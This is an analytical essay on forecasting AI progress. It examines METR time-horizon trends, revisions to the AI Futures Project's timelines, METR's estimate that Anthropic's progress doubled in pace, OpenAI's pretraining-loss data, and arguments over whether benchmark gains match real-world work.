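The largest change came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, as long as companies did not deliberately slow down. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. It is more demanding than the Automated Coder, and in August even Kokotajlo had given only a 50 percent chance of reaching it before 2029. In his version of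 the group's model, the most aggressive of the three, an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one the group inferred from METR's estimate had less than a 4 percent chance. The group looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

The time horizon alone would not have justified this revision. In February, the group wrote that a typical run of its original model, at the pace of *AI 2027*, would reach an 80% horizon of about three workweeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is about 8 hours if it is a fifth of its 50% horizon, as is typical. At the current pace of growth, that would reach about 17 hours by the end of the year. By this rough estimate, horizons are about ten months behind *AI 2027*, even though the group's forecast date is again close to the scenario's.

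### Do the errors share a direction?

Some forecasts were too high and others too low, but those made around the same time tended to err in the same direction. Early 2025 forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were all too high, while the main forecasts of time horizons for 2026 were too low. Forecasters drew on the same few benchmarks and read each other's work, so several similar errors are weaker evidence of a general bias than they seem.

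Many of the errors followed the release or announcement of a surprising model. Epoch AI reported that, in a survey of 421 people, the median forecast for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was about 30 percent too low among forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10 percent too high among those made afterwards. Greenblatt moved his forecasts later after GPT-5 and found by early 2026 that progress had been faster than he predicted. Forecasters have to respond to new evidence, but a single model can be several months ahead of or behind the trend, partly because of luck in measurement.

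The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in a row in 2026, which may be a warning sign. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next time should move it now, so the direction of revisions should be unpredictable. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in the same direction would happen one time in four, so this is only slight evidence that the group changed its mind too slowly. The group also moved its dates later in 2025, which counts against a lasting bias.

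### Did extrapolation do better than judgment?

The survey allows a direct comparison, because it asked about the same three benchmarks as Pimpale and colleagues:

| Benchmark | Extrapolation | Median of survey | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The survey and the forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues did about equally well on the first two benchmarks, but the survey did far better on RE-Bench. The respondents had an advantage because many knew o3's results, which Pimpale and colleagues did not include. Many also extrapolated trends themselves. The survey did worst on Cybench, and Epoch AI attributes the error partly to respondents who ignored the existing trend and simply argued that the benchmark was hard.

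The respondents also judged their uncertainty about benchmarks reasonably well. Their 80 percent intervals contained the result 81 percent of the time on average across the survey's five benchmarks, but only 70 percent of the time for Cybench. They did worse on the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Only 58 percent of their intervals contained the true figure of $30.4 billion a year, and the median forecast was $16 billion.

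For time horizons, we can check what simple extrapolation would have predicted for GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, when METR's figure was about 40 hours:

| Starting model | Doubling time | Models behind the doubling time | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1 hour | 7 months | Since 2019, original tasks | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 5.3 hours | 196 days | Since 2019, revised tasks | 15 hours |
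| Claude Opus 4.5, 5.3 hours | 131 days | Since 2023, revised tasks | 24 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 5.3 hours | 89 days | Since 2024, revised tasks | 48 hours |

The forecast based on the shortest record of past releases was the most accurate. The seven-month doubling trend that METR featured most prominently in March 2025 gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of almost seven after only 18 months. METR noted at the time that progress might have been faster since 2024, but a record that short could easily have been misleading.

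Human adjustments to a trend have a mixed record. Greenblatt's small reduction for GPT-5 improved on the trend, and so did Cotra's increase for 2026, though it was too small. Greenblatt later expected 170-day doublings, which proved less accurate than the 135-day rate he had measured for 2025. Extrapolation also requires judgment about which models to include. In January 2026 a forecaster could have defended any of METR's three revised doubling times, and the resulting predictions for September differed by a factor of more than three.

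## Can the past pace be expected to hold?

A trend line predicts a model's ability from its release date, but the date doesn't cause the improvement. GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 mainly because it was much larger. GPT-3.5 added training on human ratings, GPT-4o combined text with images and sound, and o1 was trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI also had far less money and fewer rivals when it built GPT-3 than it did by 2024. After METR published its first trend line, critics asked why models that had improved for such different reasons should fall on one line. Some suspected that people had charted AI progress in many ways and that only one with a tidy result had attracted attention.

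### What release dates stand in for

The usual argument for expecting the pace to hold is that computing power, data, staff and the efficiency of algorithms all grew fairly steadily, so each later model could draw on more of each. Averaging also makes progress steadier. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of *n* independent improvements of similar size, and each typically turns out 50 percent larger or smaller than expected. The total then typically varies by 50 ÷ √*n* percent, which is 50 percent for one improvement and 16 percent for ten. Averaging fails when one improvement is much larger than the rest, as the move to reasoning models was in 2024.

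Another explanation is that developers fix the most common failures first. An agent that often misreads error messages will fail within minutes, so its developers fix that before a flaw that appears once in a week of work. If each round of fixes halves the failure rate, the time horizon doubles, whatever technique the developers used. This would explain why different methods produced similar gains, but not why each round should take the same time.

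The early part of METR's line is also weak evidence of a steady pace, because uncertainty in the estimates could hide a large change. METR originally estimated horizons of roughly eight seconds for GPT-3 and five minutes for GPT-4. Between the two models, horizons doubled every 164 days if GPT-3's true horizon was 4 seconds, but every 307 days if it was 30 seconds.

The reply therefore supports a forecast only while the inputs keep growing. Anyone who extends the line to 2028 is predicting that compute, staff and new ideas will grow at their past rates until then, or that something else will make up for any shortfall.

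### Limits on compute, power and money

Compute has the clearest limits. A commenter in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an online discussion, expected training compute to keep growing at its recent rate until 2026, when individual AI companies would complete gigawatt data centres. Each later increase in compute needs several times as much power and money as the last, and after about 2030 further increases would cost trillions of dollars.

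Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because Anthropic had been growing 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold. Two companies of equal size that grow 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year would together grow 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth rate had changed.

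Growth of 8-fold a year can't last long. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had revenue of about $30 billion a year at the end of 2025. If that grew 8-fold a year, it would reach $1.9 trillion at the end of 2027 and $15 trillion a year later, about half the size of the US economy.

The equation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* can be used to estimate roughly how much a halt in compute growth would slow progress. Half an order of magnitude more compute each year adds 0.19 units of ability, and better algorithms add 0.30. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would slow by about 40 percent, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become about six months. The real slowdown would probably be larger, because developers need compute to test new algorithms. But several of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ training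 operations, so the size of the largest affordable training run may matter less than it used to.

### Would the gains from reinforcement learning run out?

After METR's January 2026 revision showed horizons doubling about every three and a half months, some forecasters argued that the fast trend was temporary. Developers had started with very little reinforcement learning and could increase it much faster than their total compute, but only until it took up a large share of the total. An invented example shows the effect, with total compute tripling every year:

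| Year | Total training compute | Share for reinforcement learning | Compute for reinforcement learning | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 1 | |
| 2 | 300 | 10% | 30 | 30-fold |
| 3 | 900 | 50% | 450 | 15-fold |
| 4 | 2,700 | 50% | 1,350 | 3-fold |

Once its share stops rising, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as everything else. On this argument, doubling times would lengthen during 2026 or 2027 and return to about seven months. The comment in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* had made a similar case and predicted that the speedup would push the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

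METR's figures from November 2026 show no such slowdown. The doubling time was 3.6 months, almost the same as before. If horizons had doubled every seven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they would have taken 19 months longer to reach GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours. Even if the newer tasks inflated Astra's horizon by half, the model would still be more than a year ahead of that pace.

This doesn't rule out a slowdown that had just begun. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, a constant doubling time of 3.5 months predicts 33 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If growth had instead slowed steadily from January, on course for a doubling time of seven months by the end of the year, the prediction would be 26 hours. METR's estimate of 40 hours is closer to 33, but its measurements can't reliably distinguish 33 hours from 26. The argument also allowed for the full slowdown to come in 2027.

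A related worry is that agents improved because developers let them use more and more computation on each task, which would eventually become too expensive to continue. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against this. A comment on the article suggests checking whether the cost of running the agents on METR's tasks doubles faster than the horizon. If the two double together, having an agent do an hour's worth of human work costs the same as before, but if cost doubles faster, agents eventually become more expensive than the people they replace.

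### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The main reason to expect faster progress is that AI now does some of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This doesn't mean that progress was eight times as fast. Thomas Kwa argued in *Notes*, METR's collection of informal research updates, that under standard economic assumptions Anthropic's figures imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled what individual researchers could do. Even that wouldn't necessarily double the pace of progress, because researchers still have to wait for their experiments to run.

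METR tried to measure the pace itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, ending on 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

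The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| What METR estimated | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1- to 2.9-fold |
| Models from all developers | 1.4-fold |
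| Overall judgment on well-specified tasks at Anthropic | About 2-fold (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

Anthropic's progress sped up to 1.9 times its earlier rate. METR gave two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. In either case, the industry as a whole has sped up by less than the headline figure.

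METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Measured in doublings, that share alone is 2^0.8 = 1.74-fold, close to the 1.7-fold that Lifland and colleagues inferred. The estimate of AI's share is much less certain than the speed-up itself. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal polls, some staff estimated speed-ups as high as 12-fold, but METR gave these estimates little weight because the staff had not thought about them for long. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI had not yet carried out any major, high-impact model-training task independently.

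Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Its confidential central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace, plausibly due to AI, as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged from the published assessment that Anthropic had by then crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

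Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic, quoted by METR, says it redacted confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. One Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation for the acceleration is published only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Readers who accept the 80 percent figure are therefore relying mainly on METR's judgment.

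### Other readings of Anthropic's scores

The released models alone could fit a simpler account, in which Anthropic's scores jumped once with Claude Mythos Preview and then kept rising at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this a valid reading of the public data but argues that the unreleased models rule it out because their scores are too high for the old rate.

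dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and proposed a combination. If one leaves out the smaller Sonnet models, the scores fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to put the new model to use, it is 1.69 times as steep. A jump and a change of slope can look like a single steep line when there are so few models.

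dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times its old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice that rate only recently. The post also lists ordinary causes that could explain part of the change. Two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. AI assistance has its own cost limits as well. At OpenAI, heavy users' spending on AI tokens seems to have doubled in five weeks to $7,500 a day per researcher, and only a few more doublings would be affordable even if the true cost is a tenth of that.

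A third reading is that Anthropic was catching up. In a comment on METR's assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration came mostly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, and the frontier followed whichever was ahead. On this account, the recent change happened because Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did, and it can be explained without AI systems doing AI research.

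The catch-up explanation fits METR's lower figure for all developers, but Anthropic's earlier pace was not especially slow. Anthropic's own index rose 10 points in the eight months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about 15 points a year. Epoch AI's slope for reasoning models is 14 points a year, on a similar scale. Anthropic may therefore have already had much of the benefit. If so, catching up can explain only part of a rise to nearly twice that pace.

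### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November 2026, the pretraining loss of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate this loss, also called log-perplexity. One takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm and averages the results. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, then

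log-perplexity = (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.39.

The perplexity is *e*^1.39 = 4, so the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means perplexity itself fell by 2 percent a year in the first period and 14 percent a year in the second.

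Under the standard scaling laws, the decline should have slowed, because each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable error. If that fraction is 10 percent, the avoidable error falls from 1 to 0.9 and then to 0.81, so each step is smaller than the last. A sevenfold faster decline therefore requires a very large increase in compute, much better algorithms, or both. OpenAI's chart does not show which, because it omits training compute.

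The slow stretch may be as unusual as the fast one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was barely better by this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5, a larger model, did about as well as GPT-5.5 did a year later. So part of the fall in early 2026 only brought OpenAI back to GPT-4.5's level, and the clearest new progress came with the GPT-6 models.

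gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI researchers. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together. Once the company had solved its problems, it could apply the accumulated ideas and use the extra hardware it had acquired in the meantime. The steep decline would then flatten when the backlog ran out. Measurement could also be a factor. Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledged that its sample of code was small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison if the company did not correct for it.

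A sevenfold change in this measure does not mean that agents improve seven times faster. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for overall capability. GPT-6 Astra had far better pretraining than its predecessors, yet its ECI score was almost exactly on the existing trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis for why capability indexes show no matching break. Models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work, so a model with better pretraining might gain less from the extra text than an older one. METR published this as a note that received less review than its usual research.

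Better pretraining may still lead to better agents after a delay. Kaplan says pretraining loss can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, and developers may need several months to learn how best to train the new models further. OpenAI's results also weaken the prediction of a slowdown after reinforcement learning. Even if reinforcement learning has few gains left to offer, pretraining could replace it as a source of progress for a while.

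### What each possibility does to a forecast

The fitted line for Anthropic's recent models rises by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. For a milestone 30 points above the current best score, the readings of METR's data lead to quite different dates:

| What happens next | Points a year | Time to gain 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The pace returns to its earlier rate | 15 | 24 months |
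| The slope that follows dprkay's jump continues | 25 | 14 months |
| METR's fitted slope continues | 29 | 12 months |
| The pace starts at 29 and doubles over the year | 29, rising to 58 | 9 months |

A single jump makes forecasts from the old trend wrong by a fixed amount of time. If Mythos Preview moved everything forward by six months and the old slope then resumed, a forecaster should start from the current level, keep the old slope and expect every milestone six months earlier. If the slope became steeper, the error would be larger for later milestones. The old trend might be nearly right for a milestone six months away, but a year too late for a milestone two years away.

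The last row describes acceleration that feeds on itself, as better models speed up research and so produce better models sooner. Cotra writes that naively extrapolating this leads to superintelligence within a year. But the loop strengthens only if research speeds up by more than further improvements become harder to find. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. About a year of evidence, in which the pace perhaps doubled, is too little to tell whether the loop strengthens or fades.

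Deliberate slowdowns are a separate risk to any forecast. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted about two weeks each, too short to affect a yearly trend. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. How long they waited would depend on progress in safety research, which can't be predicted from past releases.

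### Observations that could settle the question

If AI research assistance is the main cause, the other leading developers should speed up as their agents improve, and METR's industry-wide figure should rise from 1.4 towards 2. If Anthropic was only catching up, that figure should stay at 1.4, and Anthropic's slope should level off. The explanations differ less about Anthropic's next few models, which could score well under any of them.

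OpenAI's next few pretraining results will test gw's explanation. If the decline in loss came from a backlog of ideas and hardware, it should slow during 2027, because a backlog can be used up only once. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. Models trained with the same methods would then follow one curve, while better algorithms would produce a lower loss for the same compute.

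METR's doubling time, calculated only from models released since mid-2026, is the useful check on the reinforcement learning argument. A rise towards seven months would support the argument if the share of compute that developers spend on reinforcement learning increased little further.

Some of these differences will take a long time to detect. After six months, a pace of 29 points a year produces a score 7 points higher than a pace of 15, but only 2 points higher than a pace of 25. Anthropic's 95 percent range for a single model, Opus 5, was about 9 points wide. By mid-2027, a few strong or weak models in a row could show whether Anthropic has returned to its old pace, but probably not whether METR or dprkay has the better estimate of the new one.

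## Do measured gains amount to the milestones people care about?

A forecaster who knew next year's doubling time exactly could predict when agents will reach a certain score, but would still have to decide which score corresponds to the milestone. This is trivial for some milestones, since an agent that completes 167-hour software tasks half the time has a 167-hour time horizon by definition. But most people want to know something else, such as when a company could do without its programmers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The graph does not show what time horizon that would require.

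### How long a task must an Automated Coder complete?

The AI Futures Project makes this step explicit for its Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than lose the AI. The milestone can be reached without anyone losing a job and without the AI matching every engineer at every task. It depends on the company's preference, which no benchmark can measure directly.

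To get a date from METR's trend, the group therefore had to guess what 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Daniel Kokotajlo's cut from three years to one, which Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute to the "impressiveness" of Claude Opus 4.6, removes

log₂(3 ÷ 1) = 1.58 doublings.

The time saved depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Who used it | Time removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR, November 2026 | 5.7 months |
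| 4 months | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 6.3 months |
| 4.5 months | Lifland, April 2026 | 7.1 months |
| 7 months | METR, March 2025 | 11.1 months |

Kokotajlo's median date moved about a year and a half earlier in that update, so the new requirement could account for roughly a third of the move. Opus 4.6 also affected the trend, because the group added the model's measured horizon to it. Using one model to revise both the requirement and the trend isn't necessarily a mistake, but if Opus 4.6 was unusually good for its date, both changes would bias the forecast in the same direction.

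Disagreements about the required horizon have a limited effect on the forecast date because horizons grow exponentially. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is about 8 hours if it has the typical ratio to the model's 50% horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, the 80% horizon would reach a workyear of 2,000 hours in 29 months and three workyears in 34 months. Requiring ten workyears instead of one would delay the forecast date by only a year.

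The requirement matters less still if the doublings themselves get faster. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10 percent less time than the last. Then *n* doublings take

36 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months.

Agents would reach one workyear in about 20 months and three workyears in about 23, and would pass every finite length within 36. Lowering the requirement from three workyears to one would bring the date forward by only a little over two months. Assuming that doublings speed up would bring the one-workyear date forward by more than eight months, but the existing data don't establish the right percentage for that speedup.

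### Coding speed-up and revenue

By August 2026, the group considered these weaknesses serious enough to look for other measures. Lifland and colleagues wrote that people disagree strongly about how much horizon growth should accelerate, and that this disagreement can lead to very different predictions. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, their measure of how much AI speeds up software engineers.

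Uplift is closer to what the definition describes. If AI makes a company's engineers 20 times as fast, the company would lose 95 percent of its coding output by giving up the AI, and it could plausibly prefer to lose the engineers. The group's full model puts the required uplift at 32 in the median case. Kokotajlo used 20 in the simple version because the full model ignores the possibility that AI could do the coding without people, but less efficiently. Requiring 32 instead of 20 adds 0.7 doublings to the forecast, or three and a half months at his estimated doubling time of five months.

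The growth rate of uplift is hard to estimate. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The amount above 1 grew 12-fold, or 3.6 doublings, so it doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. Employees probably exaggerate how much AI helps them, but if they overstated the gain by the same factor in both surveys, the doubling time would be unaffected. METR's much lower estimate is biased downward because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part in the study.

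The third measure is the revenue of AI companies. Customers use agents on their own work, so revenue avoids one weakness of benchmarks, their artificial tasks. Claude Code was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. But deciding what revenue corresponds to an Automated Coder is no easier than deciding what time horizon does, and a price cut can change revenue without any change in ability. Kokotajlo also chose the inputs to all three methods, so their similar dates are weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be.

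### Passing a test and doing the job

Agents may also do better on test tasks than on real work of the same length. If so, an agent with a measured horizon of one year could not do a year-long project at a company. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear.

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described a study of this question based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, and METR published the results in March 2026. Maintainers of some of the benchmark's projects reviewed agent-written code changes that had passed the automatic tests. They would have refused to merge roughly half, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they also rejected some human-written fixes. Besides checking that the bug is gone, as a test does, a maintainer has to consider whether the change breaks something else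 and whether the next programmer will be able to understand it.

If an agent passes the tests on 80 percent of bugs and maintainers would accept half of those changes, its real success rate is 40 percent. Its odds of success fall from 4 to 0.67, a factor of six. On METR's curve with the typical slope of 0.86, that drop makes the time horizon about eight times shorter, a difference of three doublings. The study probably overstates the difference for agents in ordinary use, because its agents had no chance to revise their work after a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer would.

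METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that when progress was easy to verify, as in finding security flaws or making a program faster, agents at AI companies completed projects that would take experts days or weeks. The agents were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment or anticipating an adversary.

In their November tests, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. That bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's own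 staff. The ratings suggest fast improvement, but two verbal grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Work inside OpenAI and Google

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports on real tasks that OpenAI's researchers give to agents. In it, the company announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. The definition does not include a minimum success rate.

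Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) examined how coding agents were performing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
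| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In the month after OpenAI declared that it had a "research intern" for tasks of a few days, agents thus completed only about a third of tasks that take most of a day. Both statements can be true, because an intern works under direction and the table includes only work done without help. But to predict the "research intern" from a time horizon, a forecaster would have needed to know whether OpenAI meant work done under direction or without help.

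Results also differed greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. If the two kinds of task were equally long, that gap would correspond to a 17-fold difference in time horizon on METR's typical curve. Researchers use agents heavily despite low success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day.

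Applying METR's formula to the table gives an approximate time horizon. In October, the odds of success were 0.85 for the shorter range and 0.54 for the longer one. If the middle of each range is taken as 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the odds fell by a factor of 1.58 when task length doubled, which gives a slope of 0.66 and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is about a workweek, 18 times as long. OpenAI's researchers may have used weaker models for some of the tasks, which would explain part of the difference.

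Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on one of its models, also reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development from agents inside the company. It says some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

### Naam's argument

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the two companies' data to argue that forecasts based on METR's trend are badly wrong about real work. Naam compares a model's 80% horizon on tasks done inside the company with an estimate based on benchmarks, made by converting the same model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into an 80% METR horizon. The benchmark estimate is 33 times the horizon on internal tasks at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

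For the best models available on 1 September, the same conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. An agent that reaches 80% reliability only on jobs of about ten minutes seems very far from replacing an engineering department. Naam attributes the gap to the way benchmarks are made, because tasks that can be mechanically marked pass or fail tend to be more clear-cut than real work, even in computer science.

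One reply is that some tasks in the companies' data may be impossible for any agent. An agent might lack permission to use a system, or need information that a colleague never wrote down. If 15% of tasks are impossible, the agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With METR's typical slope, this cuts its 80% horizon to a fifth. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon.

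Impossible tasks could therefore reduce Naam's 33 to about 7, but they explain much less of the gap at 50 percent success. With the same 15 percent of impossible tasks, the 50 percent horizon falls by only a third, which would leave most of the 18-fold gap. Whether to exclude these tasks also depends on the milestone. A company deciding whether it needs human colleagues should count a task that a colleague could have done by asking someone a question. Failure on a task that nobody could have done is not evidence about agents' abilities.

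Another objection is that Naam derives the benchmark horizons from ECI scores instead of measuring them directly. METR's 80% horizon for GPT-6 Astra, about 8 hours, is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which roughly supports the indirect method's ratio of 33. The larger ratios are less well supported. Naam calculates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September, more than three times METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days later and scored higher on the ECI than any of them.

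The internal horizons are uncertain too. They fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that task length hardly affects difficulty for AI. If the same is true of real tasks, an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time on 12-minute tasks would do almost as well on 30-minute ones. A slightly higher success rate could then move its horizon from 12 minutes to 30 and cut the ratio from 33 to 13. OpenAI's human times are also estimates. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, a systematic error in human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that is far too small to explain the whole gap.

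Finally, Naam has almost no data from Anthropic, and critics suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead. Naam replies in part by criticising the company for publishing less than OpenAI does, and for redacting the most compelling evidence from METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so Anthropic would need a lead of about 18 months at the current pace to close it. Public scores show no lead of that size. In September, Anthropic's best model led GPT-6 Astra by 3 ECI points on software engineering, or about three months of progress, and trailed it overall. Anthropic's lead could be larger on real work than on benchmarks, but outsiders have no figures to check this.

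### Do real-world horizons grow more slowly or only start lower?

For a long-range forecast, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. If real horizons are always 33 times shorter than measured ones, every milestone arrives five doublings later than the benchmark trend implies. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a delay of 18 months, whether the milestone is near or far. If real horizons also double more slowly, the delay is longer for more distant milestones. At five months per doubling, ten doublings take 50 months instead of 36.

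Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. The success rates in the table above allow a rough check over a longer period. In March, the odds of success were 0.30 for the shorter tasks and 0.15 for the longer ones, which implies a slope of 1 and a 50% horizon of 51 minutes. By October, the 50% horizon was 2.2 hours, so it had doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months.

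The answer changes if the slope is held fixed, and METR found that a curve with one slope for all agents best predicted its results. With a slope of 0.86 in both months, the shorter tasks imply a doubling time of 4.0 months and the longer tasks 3.3 months, and METR's estimate falls between the two. Four percentages are too little data to determine which version is right.

The two versions differ most on the 80% horizon. With separate slopes, it barely rises, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, which agrees with Naam. With a shared slope, it grows exactly as fast as the 50% horizon. But both calculations extend the curve to tasks of a few minutes, even though the table includes none shorter than two hours.

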